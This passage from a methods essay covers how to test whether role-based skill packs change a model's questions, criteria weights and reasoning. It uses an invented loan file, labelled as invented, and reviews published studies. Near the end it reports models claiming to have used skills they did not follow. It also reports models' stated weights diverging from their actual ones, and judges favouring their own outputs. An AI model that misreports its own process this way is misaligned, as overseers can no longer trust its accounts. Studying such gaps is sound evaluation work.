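Before each question, DIPSY has the model list the disorders it still thinks possible, then scores the question against that list. A question gets credit if it helps distinguish among those disorders or covers something that one of the diagnoses requires, and a repeated question gets none. In one setting, GPT-5.4 reached the right diagnosis in 73.9% of interviews and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 71.1%, but Gemini averaged only 7.3 turns, against 15.1 for GPT-5.4, and scored higher on its questions (0.55 against 0.43). Two psychiatrists rated 351 of the questions, and their ratings correlated only moderately with the automatic score (0.46), so a tester shouldn't rely on small differences in it.

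These studies compare models rather than roles, but their scores can also be used to compare packs. The main difficulty is that a loan has no single correct set of questions. Market size, for example, matters a good deal under the growth investor's criteria but hardly at all under the credit officer's. The tester can score each run against both sets of criteria to see whether a pack improves questioning by its own standard, by the other's, or by neither. Including an ordinary lending checklist, asked in a fixed order, also helps, and is similar to Marozzo and Liò's fixed-question baseline. If the pack's questions do no better than the checklist, adapting them to Marlow has added little.

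A good set of questions can still lead to a bad conclusion. Huang and colleagues gave several models the same finished dialogue from the guessing game, and some identified the answer much more reliably than others. The same test for the loan example gives both packs the same complete set of questions and answers, then compares their recommendations. If the recommendations still differ, the choice of questions can't be the only reason.

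### The smart-contract audits

Coding questions takes time, and some researchers compare entire traces automatically instead. The most relevant example is *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold and transfer money, and an audit checks it for security flaws. The study compared 40 audits with and without 83 auditing skills installed, in seven combinations of agent software and model. The agents could decide whether to open a skill.

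The study summarized each run in two ways. The first was the proportion of the agent's actions in each of ten categories, such as reasoning, reading files, searching text and opening skills. The second was an embedding of the text, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each audit, the researchers subtracted the result without skills from the result with them, then tested whether the average difference across the 40 audits was zero. They used Hotelling's T², which extends the paired t-test to several measurements at once, and obtained p-values by randomly flipping the signs of the differences. Six of the seven combinations shifted significantly in at least one summary.

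How often the agents opened a skill makes this result rather puzzling:

| Agent software and model | Audits in which it opened a skill | Significant shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 40 of 40 | Yes |
| Antigravity, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13 of 40 | Yes |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.1 | 3 of 40 | Yes |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 40 | Yes |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 of 40 | Yes |
| Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 of 40 | Yes |
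| Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 of 40 | No |

Three combinations never opened a skill, and two of those still shifted. The contents of the skills can't have caused this.

One explanation is that seeing the names and descriptions of 83 auditing skills influenced these agents. *Lost in Implicit Routing* provides evidence that such text can affect behavior. With 1,000 irrelevant skills installed, agents opened only 18.6% of the skills they needed on a set of ten tasks. Replacing the irrelevant skills' names, descriptions and file locations with placeholders of about the same length raised this to 63.9%, close to the 73.5% for agents with no irrelevant skills. The meaning of the irrelevant text therefore mattered, not just its length. However, that experiment involved far more skills and measured which skills agents opened, not how they examined a case.

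The other explanation is variation between runs, since most of the audit results come from one run per condition. Random variation isn't a very good explanation, because the test already allows for it. If there were no real effect, each combination would have at most about a 10% chance of a significant result in either summary, and the chance of at least two such results among the three combinations that opened no skills would be about 3%. But a change that affected a whole batch of runs, such as a model update between the two conditions, would affect all 40 audits and look like an effect of the skills. The researchers repeated the experiment three times with Codex and GPT-5.5, but that combination opened skills in every audit, and the repeats measured how many flaws it found.

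Exposure therefore seems the more likely explanation, though the study doesn't establish it. A second set of runs without skills, compared with the first by the same test, would show whether batches differ even under the same conditions. A set with placeholders instead of the descriptions would show whether the meaning of the descriptions matters.

The study also gives only indirect evidence about which questions agents ask. The ten shares don't record order, so an agent that reads the code and then runs a search looks the same as one that does the reverse. A changed embedding may reflect different vocabulary. When the researchers looked at the order of work, they found the same six broad stages across models, from reading the instructions to writing the report. The clearest changes were in Codex with GPT-5.5, which worked through checklists and ran tools that look for security flaws. Some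 of this may come from the skills' instructions, since 65 of the 83 skills contain a checklist and 19 rely on such tools.

### Direct tests of roles

Few published studies directly test whether a role changes the questions a model asks about the same document. Asaad and colleagues instead compared scores and explanations, and *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) compared the quality of answers with and without a persona.

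The closest test is *Persona-SQ* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), in which GPT-4o suggested questions about 250 financial, legal and academic documents, with and without a description of the reader, such as an investor or regulator. The paper measured the similarity of the questions' embeddings, with 100 as the maximum. With reader descriptions, average similarity fell from 96.5 to 89.9 for financial documents and from 95.8 to 84.4 for legal ones, so the questions varied more.

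This doesn't isolate the effect of the role. Each profession came with five goals, such as a regulator's aim to "assess potential future corporate risks", which nearly prescribed questions about risk. The system also discarded questions that another model judged a poor fit for the reader, which would exaggerate any difference between professions. The role was also assigned to the reader rather than the model, which considerably weakened its effect in the finance study. A cleaner test would assign the job title to the model, leave out the goals and keep every question. Coding the questions by topic would then show whether the topics had changed or only the wording.

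Brennan and Cheong describe a more recent system in which six personas rewrite the same query before searching an archive of about 6,900 documents. They propose measuring how far the rewritten queries diverge and how much the retrieved documents overlap, but they give no figures for either. Personas that sound different may still search for the same things. An early version of the system included a legal scholar and a Socratic questioner, and Brennan and Cheong expected both to search for precedent and for the strongest argument on each side. They replaced such characters with roles that have explicit search rules, including what kinds of material to give low priority. These rules should make the queries diverge, but most of the divergence will come from the rules themselves.

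## Finding out which criteria the model applies

In two runs, the model can work through the same questions about Marlow in the same order and still treat the answers differently. Weak collateral might be a minor drawback in one run and a reason to refuse the loan in the other. To find such differences, the tester has to recover the model's rubric.

A stated rubric is what the model writes when asked for its criteria. A revealed rubric is the set of weights on criteria that best accounts for the model's judgments. A skill pack can change one without changing the other, so a test needs to measure both.

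### Asking the model for its rubric

The tester loads the pack, describes the task in a line or two, and asks the model to name the criteria it will use and divide 100 points among them. The model shouldn't have the loan file yet, because if it had seen the file it might choose criteria that suit a conclusion it had already reached. It's also worth asking the model, in a separate run, to divide the points among a fixed list of criteria. The list should be identical for both packs, so that the weights can be compared, and should include some criteria that neither pack mentions, such as the managers' record.

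The answers to the open request are predictable with the two invented packs. The credit-officer pack, for example, contains the weights 60%, 30% and 10%, so if the model repeats them, we learn only that it read the pack. Stated weights are more informative when the model has only the role line, or when they are for criteria the pack leaves out.

Models are also unreliable at assigning many weights at once. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) cites evidence that their numerical ratings are inconsistent and affected by anchoring. Its alternative is to ask the model which criterion in each pair matters more and calculate weights from the answers. Four criteria make six pairs, or 12 questions if the tester asks about each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the criterion named first. But the method treats every preference as equally strong, so it recovers the ranking of the criteria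 better than the size of their weights.

Even carefully elicited weights may not match what the model does. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose between options such as condos according to random weights on five attributes. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights. The researchers then estimated each model's weights from new choices and, in separate conversations, asked the model to report them. Reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the training, the models' reports had almost no correlation with those weights, so the trained models weren't just guessing. But a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlation to about 0.75. Weights that come from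 a pack may behave differently, but a tester shouldn't assume that a stated rubric is the one the model uses.

### Sixteen versions of one loan file

To infer which criteria the model applies, the tester varies the case and records how the score changes. Researchers who study human experts call this method policy capturing.

Suppose the tester writes 16 versions of Marlow's file, with cash flow fixed at $1.5 million. Four attributes each have a favorable and an unfavorable level:

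- **Debt:** no other debt, or another loan that costs $500,000 a year.
- **Growth:** sales rose by 30% last year, or by 5%.
- **Management record:** the directors ran their previous company profitably for ten years, or it failed.
- **Collateral:** the factory is worth $5 million, or $3 million.

The 16 files cover every combination of the four attributes, so each attribute is favorable in eight files and varies independently of the other three. Real loan files are rarely balanced this way. If fast-growing companies also tend to carry more debt, it's hard to separate the effects of growth and debt.

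The attribute levels lie on either side of the packs' cutoffs. For example, the credit officer's minimum ratio of cash flow to loan payments is 1.25, and the ratio is 1.5 with no other debt and 1.0 with the second loan. Each change has to appear in every document that mentions the attribute, or the model may react to a contradiction between documents. The tester should change an attribute rather than delete it. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found that when an attribute of a simulated survey respondent was missing, the model's answers seemed to rely on another attribute instead.

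In each run, the model reads one version under one pack and gives it a score from 0 to 100. These are invented averages over five runs, with + for the favorable level:

| Debt | Growth | Management | Collateral | Credit-officer pack | Growth-investor pack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| − | − | − | − | 15 | 26 |
| − | − | − | + | 33 | 24 |
| − | − | + | − | 29 | 38 |
| − | − | + | + | 43 | 44 |
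| − | + | − | − | 19 | 52 |
| − | + | − | + | 33 | 50 |
| − | + | + | − | 29 | 68 |
| − | + | + | + | 47 | 74 |
| + | − | − | − | 43 | 32 |
| + | − | − | + | 61 | 34 |
| + | − | + | − | 53 | 48 |
| + | − | + | + | 67 | 58 |
| + | + | − | − | 55 | 62 |
| + | + | − | + | 69 | 64 |
| + | + | + | − | 61 | 74 |
| + | + | + | + | 79 | 84 |

For each pack, the tester fits this regression:

score = a + b₁ × debt + b₂ × growth + b₃ × management + b₄ × collateral + error

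Each attribute is coded 1 when favorable and 0 when not, so its weight b is the number of points a file gains when the attribute is favorable. In a balanced design, b is the average score of the files where the attribute is favorable minus the average score of the others. Under the credit-officer pack, the eight files without other debt average 61 and the other eight average 31, so the weight on debt is 30.

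To compare the packs, the tester subtracts the growth-investor score from the credit-officer score for each file, then runs the same regression on the 16 differences:

| | Credit-officer pack | Growth-investor pack | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debt | 30 | 10 | +20 | 15.4 to 24.6 |
| Growth | 6 | 28 | −22 | −26.6 to −17.4 |
| Management | 10 | 18 | −8 | −12.6 to −3.4 |
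| Collateral | 16 | 4 | +12 | 7.4 to 16.6 |
| Average score | 46 | 52 | −6 | −8.3 to −3.7 |

If the weights were the same under both packs, the first four differences would be close to zero. A joint test of all four gives F = 62.6, with 4 and 11 degrees of freedom, a value that would almost never occur by chance. But the intervals apply only to Marlow, so the tester should repeat the exercise with several other companies.

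The packs prescribe most of this reweighting, since they contain weights for repayment, growth and collateral. Neither pack mentions managers, so the 8-point difference on that criterion is the best evidence of a wider change in criteria. But the model might still be applying the growth-investor pack's weight on growth, if it treats a manager's good record as a sign that growth will continue. Stating the same growth forecast in every version would help to test this.

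### Harshness, scale and reweighting

The credit-officer pack lowers the average score by 6 points. A pack that was uniformly harsher, scoring every company exactly 6 points below its growth-investor score, would lower the average by the same amount, but all four weights would stay the same and the regression on the differences would give a zero for each. In the example, however, the differences range from −39 points for a fast-growing company with good managers, other debt and weak collateral to +27 for a slow-growing one with poor managers, no other debt and strong collateral.

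A pack can also scale up all the weights without changing their relative importance. If it multiplied every weight by 1.5, for example, all four could differ significantly between packs. Dividing each weight by the total corrects for this. Debt then accounts for 48% of the total under the credit-officer pack and 17% under the growth-investor pack, while growth accounts for 10% and 47%. Cosine similarity compares all the weights at once. It is 1 when two sets are proportional, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite, and here it is 0.57. Neither method helps if a very harsh pack lowers the scores of weak files to 0, because further weaknesses can't lower them any more.

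If the model gives only yes-or-no verdicts, the tester can fit a logistic regression, but each verdict contains less information than a score. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) had five models classify applicants as good or bad risks, using a set of old German consumer-credit cases. On the same 600 cases, the share classified as good ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-v3.2 to 68% for GPT-5.4-mini. Those rates alone can't show whether the models weighted the criteria differently or just had different approval thresholds. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved only 33 applicants, so the estimates of its weights are probably rough.

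Weller and Barkett also tested something very close to a credit pack that contains weights. They estimated the weights behind the bank's past decisions and described them to the models as strong, moderate or weak indicators. All five models' weights moved closer to the bank's, but the cosine similarity never exceeded 0.21. The average relative weight on the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35. The weight on foreign-worker status fell in four of the five models, although the bank's decisions had relied on it. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled that status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, while its fitted weight dropped from 0.15 to 0.03. All five models matched the bank's classifications at close to the rate of chance, so this may have been a poor task for them. Still, a model given a pack that assigns 60% of the weight to repayment may not apply that weight.

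### What the fitted weights can hide

A fitted weight combines how highly the model rates an attribute with how much that attribute counts. If the weight on ten profitable years is lower with the credit-officer pack, the model could be rating that record as less impressive, or as equally impressive but less important.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, asked 21 models which of two answers was better overall and, separately, which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity. When two models preferred different answers, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, excluding two models that were strongly affected by the order of the answers. The attribute weights that predicted a model's overall choices were stable for that model but correlated at only about 0.6 between models. Different priorities therefore seem to explain much of the disagreement, though not all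 of it, since agreement on factual accuracy was only 64.2%. The loan test can include a similar check, in which the model rates only the managers' record under each pack. If the ratings match, a difference in weight is the better explanation.

The regression also assumes that points add up, which is wrong if the model refuses every company below the cash-flow minimum. The 16 files cover every combination, so the tester can look for such rules directly. Under the credit-officer pack, strong collateral adds 16 points whether or not Marlow has other debt, so this comparison shows no sign of such a rule.

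It also helps to predict each file's score from the other 15, because a regression can fit the original data better than it predicts new data. In the example, the typical prediction error is 3.6 points under either pack, which is small compared with the main weights. In *Represented but misread* (2026), a regression that predicted the authorship of short chat messages had a correlation of 0.56 with the truth on the messages used to fit it, and 0.40 on messages held back.

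### Scoring every report by both rubrics

Fitted weights describe scores, but the tester can use cross-scoring to check whether the written reports also reflect different criteria. A neutral scorer, with no pack in its context, applies each pack's stated rubric to the reports from both packs. The scorer isn't told which pack produced each report.

Suppose the scorer marks how thoroughly each report examines four topics, from 0 to 100. The credit-officer reports average 90 for repayment, 80 for collateral, 40 for growth and 30 for the market. The growth-investor reports average 60, 20, 90 and 80. Software then applies the two sets of weights, because a model asked to weigh the topics itself might not follow them:

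| | Credit officer's rubric | Growth investor's rubric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credit-officer reports | 82 | 47 |
| Growth-investor reports | 51 | 81 |

Reports written with the credit-officer pack score 31 points higher under the credit officer's rubric and 34 points lower under the other one. The gain alone doesn't show that the pack improves reports, because the model had the credit officer's rubric in its context when it wrote them. If the reports had scored higher under both rubrics, they would probably be more thorough in general. To decide which reports are better for the bank, the tester needs a standard from outside both packs, such as a lending policy that the bank wrote earlier.

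The choice of scorer can also bias the results. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that models give their own outputs too much credit even on objective criteria. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if it was their own. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. If the same model wrote the reports under both packs, much of this bias should cancel out, but a scorer from another family is still safer. A headings-only report is a useful check here too.

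Cross-scoring measures coverage, which isn't quite the same as weight. A report can discuss growth at length and then recommend refusal because of debt.

### Published studies of roles and criteria

Three studies come close to testing whether a role changes a model's criteria, but none estimates how much weight each criterion gets under different roles on the same set of varied cases.

The most direct evidence on the criteria a model states comes from Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*. They had a model take the roles of user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist, and in each role write criteria for judging answers to a question, weighted from 1 to 3. When the question asked for an analysis of every company on the NASDAQ exchange, a generic evaluator's criteria rewarded listing them all, while the combined criteria from the five roles rewarded admitting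 that this was impractical.

A judge then used the criteria to pick the better answer on two benchmarks. These are the accuracy figures for a small model, Qwen2.5-3B:

| Source of the criteria | RewardBench-2 | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generic evaluator, once | 40.3% | 40.9% |
| One role | 33.0–37.8% | 36.2–44.8% |
| Generic evaluator, five times | 43.9% | 45.1% |
| Five roles combined | 51.2% | 55.1% |

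The five roles did better than five attempts by the generic evaluator, so more sampling alone doesn't explain the gain. On RewardBench-2, each role on its own did worse than the generic evaluator, perhaps because a single role covered less.

The job titles may have had little to do with this. Each role's prompt also listed eight concerns, such as "Would this survive peer review?" for the domain expert, so the prompts prescribed many of the different criteria. Accuracy also doesn't measure how much the criteria or weights differed. A useful control would keep the five lists of concerns and remove the titles.

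*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared giving agents only a job title with giving them the title and a list of duties, using eight models and 12,392 runs. In one task, agents acted as the chairs who decide whether a conference accepts a paper. They could read the paper, three vague reviews that disagreed with the conference's actual decision, and one specific review that agreed with it. Agents sided with the vague majority in 48% of decisions when given only the title, and in 28% when also given the duties.

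Even when they had only the paper, these agents disagreed with the real outcome in 31% of decisions under the title alone and 34% under the duties. The vague majority therefore raised the disagreement rate by 17 points under the title alone and not at all under the duties. These differences roughly show how much weight the agents gave to the number of reviewers.

This may not be purely a change of criteria, though. The duties told agents to override a recommendation that "merely tallies votes", so they prescribed the main change. Agreement with a well-argued majority also fell, from 99% to 91%, which suggests that the duties made agents somewhat less willing to follow any majority. Across both prompts, GPT-5.6 Luna followed 72% of vague majorities that wanted to reject a good paper, but only 15% of those that wanted to accept a weak one. Harshness, in the form of a high bar for acceptance,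 explains that gap better than respect for majorities does.

The logs show that the typical run opened every file in the case, so failing to open the dissenting review probably isn't why agents followed the majority. However, opening a file doesn't guarantee careful use of it. The study can't isolate the effect of the title, because every run had one. It also didn't compare the duties with unrelated text of equal length.

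*Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) uses a single court decision as the evidence in each case. Two models, o1 and Llama 3.3 70B, summarized 200 Swiss decisions with no assigned role and in several legal roles. Other models listed the facts and legal arguments in each decision, labeled each one as favorable or unfavorable to one side, and checked which ones each summary included.

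In criminal cases, summaries from every role included a larger share of the arguments unfavorable to the defendant than of the favorable ones. By GPT-4o's labels, the gap was 9.3 percentage points for the prosecutor and 2.5 for the defense attorney. The roles differed little in which side's facts they favored. Summaries written with no role favored facts that helped the defendant by 4.7 points, compared with 1.2 points for the defense attorney's summaries.

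Three human annotators with Swiss legal training saw a much bigger difference. They judged all of o1's defense summaries to be favorable to the defense, compared with fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. But they read only five criminal cases, and may have been responding to tone and order as well as content. The prompts would have affected both tone and order, because they told the defense attorney to start with arguments for the client and rebut the other side, and the prosecutor to consider both sides and start with the facts. The study therefore shows that a role with its instructions can change what a model selects from a document. It doesn't show what the role does without those instructions, or how the model would weigh the material in a verdict, since the model never had to give one.

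A longer description of a person may not solve this problem. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a model interview 46 people for about an hour each, then used the transcripts to predict their answers to 25 dilemmas. GPT-5 scored 40.0% with the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person. Predicting the most common answer for everyone scored 40.7%. However, adding the follow-up questions to the transcript helped the model identify the person's personality type, raising its accuracy from 32.6% to 54.3%. For 85% of the wrong predictions examined, another model found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives.

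These dilemmas were personal, whereas a profession has shared standards that a model may have learned in training. "Credit officer" could therefore convey more about how to weigh the criteria than an individual's life story does. The result matters more for a pack that imitates one particular credit officer. Its author would do better to include that officer's past decisions on difficult loans, with the reasons for them, and then use the 16 files to check whether the model weighs the criteria as the officer does.

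## Checking whether the written reasoning reflects what drove the answer

A model may write several pages of reasoning between reading Marlow's file and recommending a decision. These pages can show whether it followed up a doubt, checked a figure or dropped a line of inquiry. They can also mislead, because the model may give a reason that had no effect on its answer or leave out one that did. The tester therefore needs a way to turn the written reasoning into data, and separate tests of whether the stated reasons affected the answer.

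### Labeling each step

Alan Schoenfeld, a researcher in mathematics education, recorded students and mathematicians thinking aloud as they solved problems, and divided their work into types of episode. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, adapted his scheme to models by giving each sentence one of eight labels:

- **Read:** restate the task.
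- **Analyze:** work out how the parts of the problem relate.
- **Plan:** commit to the next steps.
- **Implement:** carry them out.
- **Explore:** try out a tentative idea.
- **Verify:** check a result or idea.
- **Monitor:** comment on progress or confusion.
- **Answer:** give the conclusion.

Here is a short invented piece of reasoning about Marlow, labeled this way:

| | Sentence | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
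| 1 | The bank wants to know whether to lend Marlow $4 million. | Read |
| 2 | Sales grew while cash flow fell, so growth can't settle this. | Analyze |
| 3 | I'll compare cash flow with payments, then the factory with the loan. | Plan |
| 4 | $1.2 million divided by $1 million is 1.2. | Implement |
| 5 | The factory covers $3 million of the $4 million. | Implement |
| 6 | Perhaps cash flow fell because the largest customer paid late. | Explore |
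| 7 | The accounts show no rise in unpaid bills, so probably not. | Verify |
| 8 | Perhaps cardboard became more expensive. | Explore |
| 9 | The file has no cardboard prices, so I'm stuck on this. | Monitor |
| 10 | If cash flow recovered to $1.5 million, the ratio would be 1.5. | Implement |
| 11 | But nothing in the file suggests that it will. | Verify |
| 12 | I recommend refusal. | Answer |

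The next step is to count the transitions from one label to another. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding*, first merge neighboring steps with the same label, so that a long calculation doesn't dominate the counts. In the example, sentences 4 and 5 merge, which leaves 11 steps and 10 transitions.

Transition entropy summarizes how varied these transitions are. If P(a, b) is the share of transitions from label a that lead to label b, and w(a) is the weight given to label a, then:

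H = Σₐ w(a) × [ −Σ_b P(a, b) log₂ P(a, b) ]

Yin and colleagues set the weights by how often each label would occur if the same transitions continued indefinitely. For one short trace, it's simpler to use the share of transitions that start from each label. Implement, Explore and Verify each lead to two different labels, once each, which gives 1 bit of entropy per starting label. Together they start 6 of the 10 transitions. Every other label has only one successor and contributes nothing, so the trace's entropy is 0.6 bits. It would be 0 if every label had only one successor, and with eight labels it can't exceed about 2.8 bits.

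Twelve sentences are far too few for a useful estimate, and entropy estimates from small samples tend to be too low. The tester should pool many runs and use the same number of transitions for each pack. For comparison, Yin and colleagues used eight labels suited to programming, and the lowest entropy they report for DeepSeek-R1-0528 is 1.69 bits, for predicting a program's output.

Their study also suggests a good overall test. A simple classifier given only features of the label sequences was 86% accurate at identifying which of four coding tasks DeepSeek-R1-0528 was doing, against 25% by chance. A tester could train one to predict which pack produced each loan report. If its accuracy is no better than 50% on runs left out of its training, these labels contain no obvious sign of the pack. But the labels don't record subject matter. Sentences 4 and 5 are both labeled Implement, although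 one is about cash flow and the other about collateral, so the tester should also give each sentence a topic code, as with questions.

Li and colleagues had GPT-5 label 410,991 sentences that 15 models wrote while solving math problems. On a hand-labeled sample, GPT-5's labels matched the human ones 86% of the time (kappa 0.83). DeepSeek-R1 used 9% of its tokens for exploring and 10% for verifying, compared with 3% and 5% for GPT-4o, which doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers. But exploration made up less than 1% of the visible answers of o1-mini and o3-mini, whose reasoning OpenAI keeps hidden. A tester who sees only the final loan report may therefore find no exploration under either pack, even if the model explored a lot.

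### How segmentation changes the result

Suppose the model had written the same twelve sentences as six paragraphs (sentences 1–3, 4–5, 6–7, 8–9, 10–11 and 12), and the tester labeled each by its first sentence. The labels would be Read, Implement, Explore, Explore, Implement, Answer. Entropy would fall only slightly, to 0.5 bits, but the labels would omit both checks, so the model would seem never to have verified anything.

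Researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a step. *TRACES* (2026) identifies four common approaches: splitting by token or sentence, by paragraph, at points the model marks or where its uncertainty changes, and by asking a model to do the splitting. Most studies split at paragraph breaks, which works fairly well. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that 82.2% of paragraphs needed only one label. Splitting 100 traces by sentence instead produced 1.63 times as many units, but the main patterns stayed broadly the same.

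Splitting a reasoning trace at paragraph breaks more often divides a single step than leaves two steps together. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), three judge models marked a change of meaning at only 28% to 34% of the breaks, and at 1% to 2.5% of the points they checked within paragraphs. Merging neighboring paragraphs that have the same label corrects much of the excess splitting.

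*Reasoning Jury* (2026) warns that a language model may split the same text differently each time, or even alter it. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used a list of transition phrases chosen for each model. This method matched 91.5% of the steps in a reference segmentation by GPT-5 Mini, and nearly all the errors were steps it failed to separate.

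Comparisons between packs can be misleading if a pack changes the layout of the written reasoning. A numbered procedure may lead a model to write shorter paragraphs and use "first" and "next" more often. A method that relies on these cues to count steps will then find more of them, even if the reasoning is the same. Splitting by sentence is less vulnerable to this problem, and a difference between packs is more convincing if it appears with both sentences and paragraphs.

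Broad labels can also hide differences in reasoning. When Chen and colleagues combined their 17 categories into five, a difference between successful and unsuccessful reasoning disappeared because one category mixed hypotheses with analogies. They also found that models rarely made substantive changes when double-checking an answer they had already reached. A credit-officer pack might therefore add many sentences labelled Verify without making the model's checks more effective.

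### Graphs of which step depends on which

A sequence of labels shows the order of the steps but not which ones the conclusion relies on, so the tester draws a graph with an arrow from each step to any later step that uses it. In the example, sentence 7 tests the idea in sentence 6, and the refusal relies on sentences 4, 5 and 11. If the model had also noted that one customer buys 40% of Marlow's output, and no arrow led from that note, the graph would show that the model didn't use that evidence.

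Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) drew graphs like this for logic puzzles. In one example, the same model solved the same puzzle twice, once through a focused chain of claims and once through a sprawling one. A score for correct answers would not show this difference. Because two runs can produce very different graphs even when nothing has changed, comparing one graph from each pack provides almost no evidence that the packs differ. Berdoz and colleagues could also use software to check each claim against the puzzle's rules. In a loan file, software can check ratios this way, but not most judgments.

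Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, applied the method to agents doing research. They ran the agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific areas, on tasks ranging from simulating molecules to identifying unknown ions in a solution. For a sample of the runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled each step as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgment, update or commitment, then linked steps that depended on each other. On 25 traces, its labels matched human experts' labels 95.7% of the time.

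| Pattern | Share of traces |
| --- | --- |
| The agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| It gathers evidence and goes on without using it | 68% |
| It states a hypothesis and never tests it | 53% |
| It revises a belief after a result refutes it | 26% |
| It tests one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

These percentages are shares of traces that contain the pattern, so the agents didn't necessarily ignore 68% of their evidence. Unused evidence appeared in 82% of traces from tasks with a set workflow and 60% of traces from tasks that required hypotheses.

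The researchers also fitted a statistical model of which runs succeeded. The AI model's reasoning ability, estimated from separate test questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation. The task and its scope accounted for 30.1%, and the scaffold, meaning the loop that prompts the AI model and passes on its tool calls, accounted for 1.5%.

The study doesn't show that a skill pack matters just as little, because neither of its two scaffolds supplied a role, a procedure for the task or a set of criteria. In one, the model wrote its reasoning and tool calls as a single stream of text, and in the other it made tool calls in a structured format. Shares of variance also depend on what the researchers vary, and here they compared three models of very different ability in two fairly similar scaffolds. The 1.5% is about success, not reasoning structure. The graphs cover only runs with the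 single-stream scaffold, so they can't show whether the scaffold changed how the agents reasoned.

Another of their experiments, which started agents off with steps from an earlier successful run, is slightly closer to a test of a pack. On workflow tasks, one or two steps raised the success rate, but where the agent had to form and test hypotheses, only a nearly complete solution helped. A pack with a short worked example might have similar limits, although giving a model a worked example is different from giving it a role.

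The three models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, in versions from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may not describe current models. A tester can still use the method to compare packs by counting how often a model uses what it has read under each one. But even with better labels, the count can miss evidence that influenced the answer if no later sentence mentions it.

### Comparing what the model claims with what changes its answer

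*Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (Hu, Qi and colleagues, July 2026) introduced BACKTRACE, a method for checking whether a model's claim to have used a skill matches the skill's effect on its answer. The researchers tested twelve models on 300 true-or-false logic puzzles built from invented words. Each model answered every puzzle without a skill and with each of six versions of a skill. After the model had committed to an answer, the researchers asked it in a separate request which skills it had used.

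For each puzzle, comparing the run with a skill to the run without one gives four possible outcomes:

| | Model claims the skill | Model doesn't claim it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer differs from the no-skill run | Faithful use | Silent uptake |
| Answer is the same | Performative use | Correct rejection |

The results for Qwen2.5-14B, which got 57% of the puzzles right without a skill, show all seven conditions at work:

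| Condition | What the model received | Accuracy (points) | Answers changed | Claimed use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No skill | The puzzle alone | Baseline | – | – |
| Correct | A procedure for reasoning forward from the facts | +17 | 29% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | The same procedure, reworded | +14 | 32% | 100% |
| Misleading | The same procedure, plus a rule that allows invalid reverse steps | +15 | 30% | 100% |
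| Name swap | The correct procedure under another skill's name | +16 | 31% | 71% |
| Content swap | Another procedure under the correct skill's name | +1 | 26% | 97% |
| Irrelevant | A complete skill for a different kind of task | +1 | 31% | 0% |

Almost all of the gain came from the skill's procedure. Renaming the skill preserved the gain, but changing the procedure under the same name eliminated it. The model's claims were a poor guide to what caused the gain, because it said it had used the skill in 97% of runs with the wrong procedure.

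More surprisingly, the column of changed answers shows that about the same share of answers changed whether the skill was correct or irrelevant. Each answer is either true or false, so every change either fixes an error or creates one, and far more of the changes were improvements when the skill was correct. With the correct skill, roughly 23% of answers went from wrong to right and 6% from right to wrong. With the irrelevant skill, the figures were roughly 16% and 15%.

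The irrelevant skill also shows why "silent uptake" is hard to interpret. In one puzzle, Qwen2.5-14B answered "false" without a skill and "true", the correct answer, with an inapplicable skill called Problem Formalization. It then reported that it hadn't used the skill. The study's definition counts this as silent uptake, but almost any extra text can change a close decision, and the model may have been right that it didn't follow the procedure. Hu and colleagues ran each condition only once, so they can't separate the influence of a skill's content from this general sensitivity to the prompt.

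The swap result is also limited because only three of the twelve models gained much from the correct skill, so the swap can identify the source of a gain only in those three. The other two were GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-nano gained 49 points with the correct skill, 43 with the name swapped, and 7 with the content swapped. For GPT-5.4-mini, the changes were 52, 50 and −1 points. On a second set of 283 math problems, none of the six models tested gained more than 3 points from the correct skill. The skills were also named after methods, such as "Forward Chaining" and "Contradiction Checking". A job title like "credit officer" may carry far more associations, so the experiment doesn't show that a role's name has no effect.

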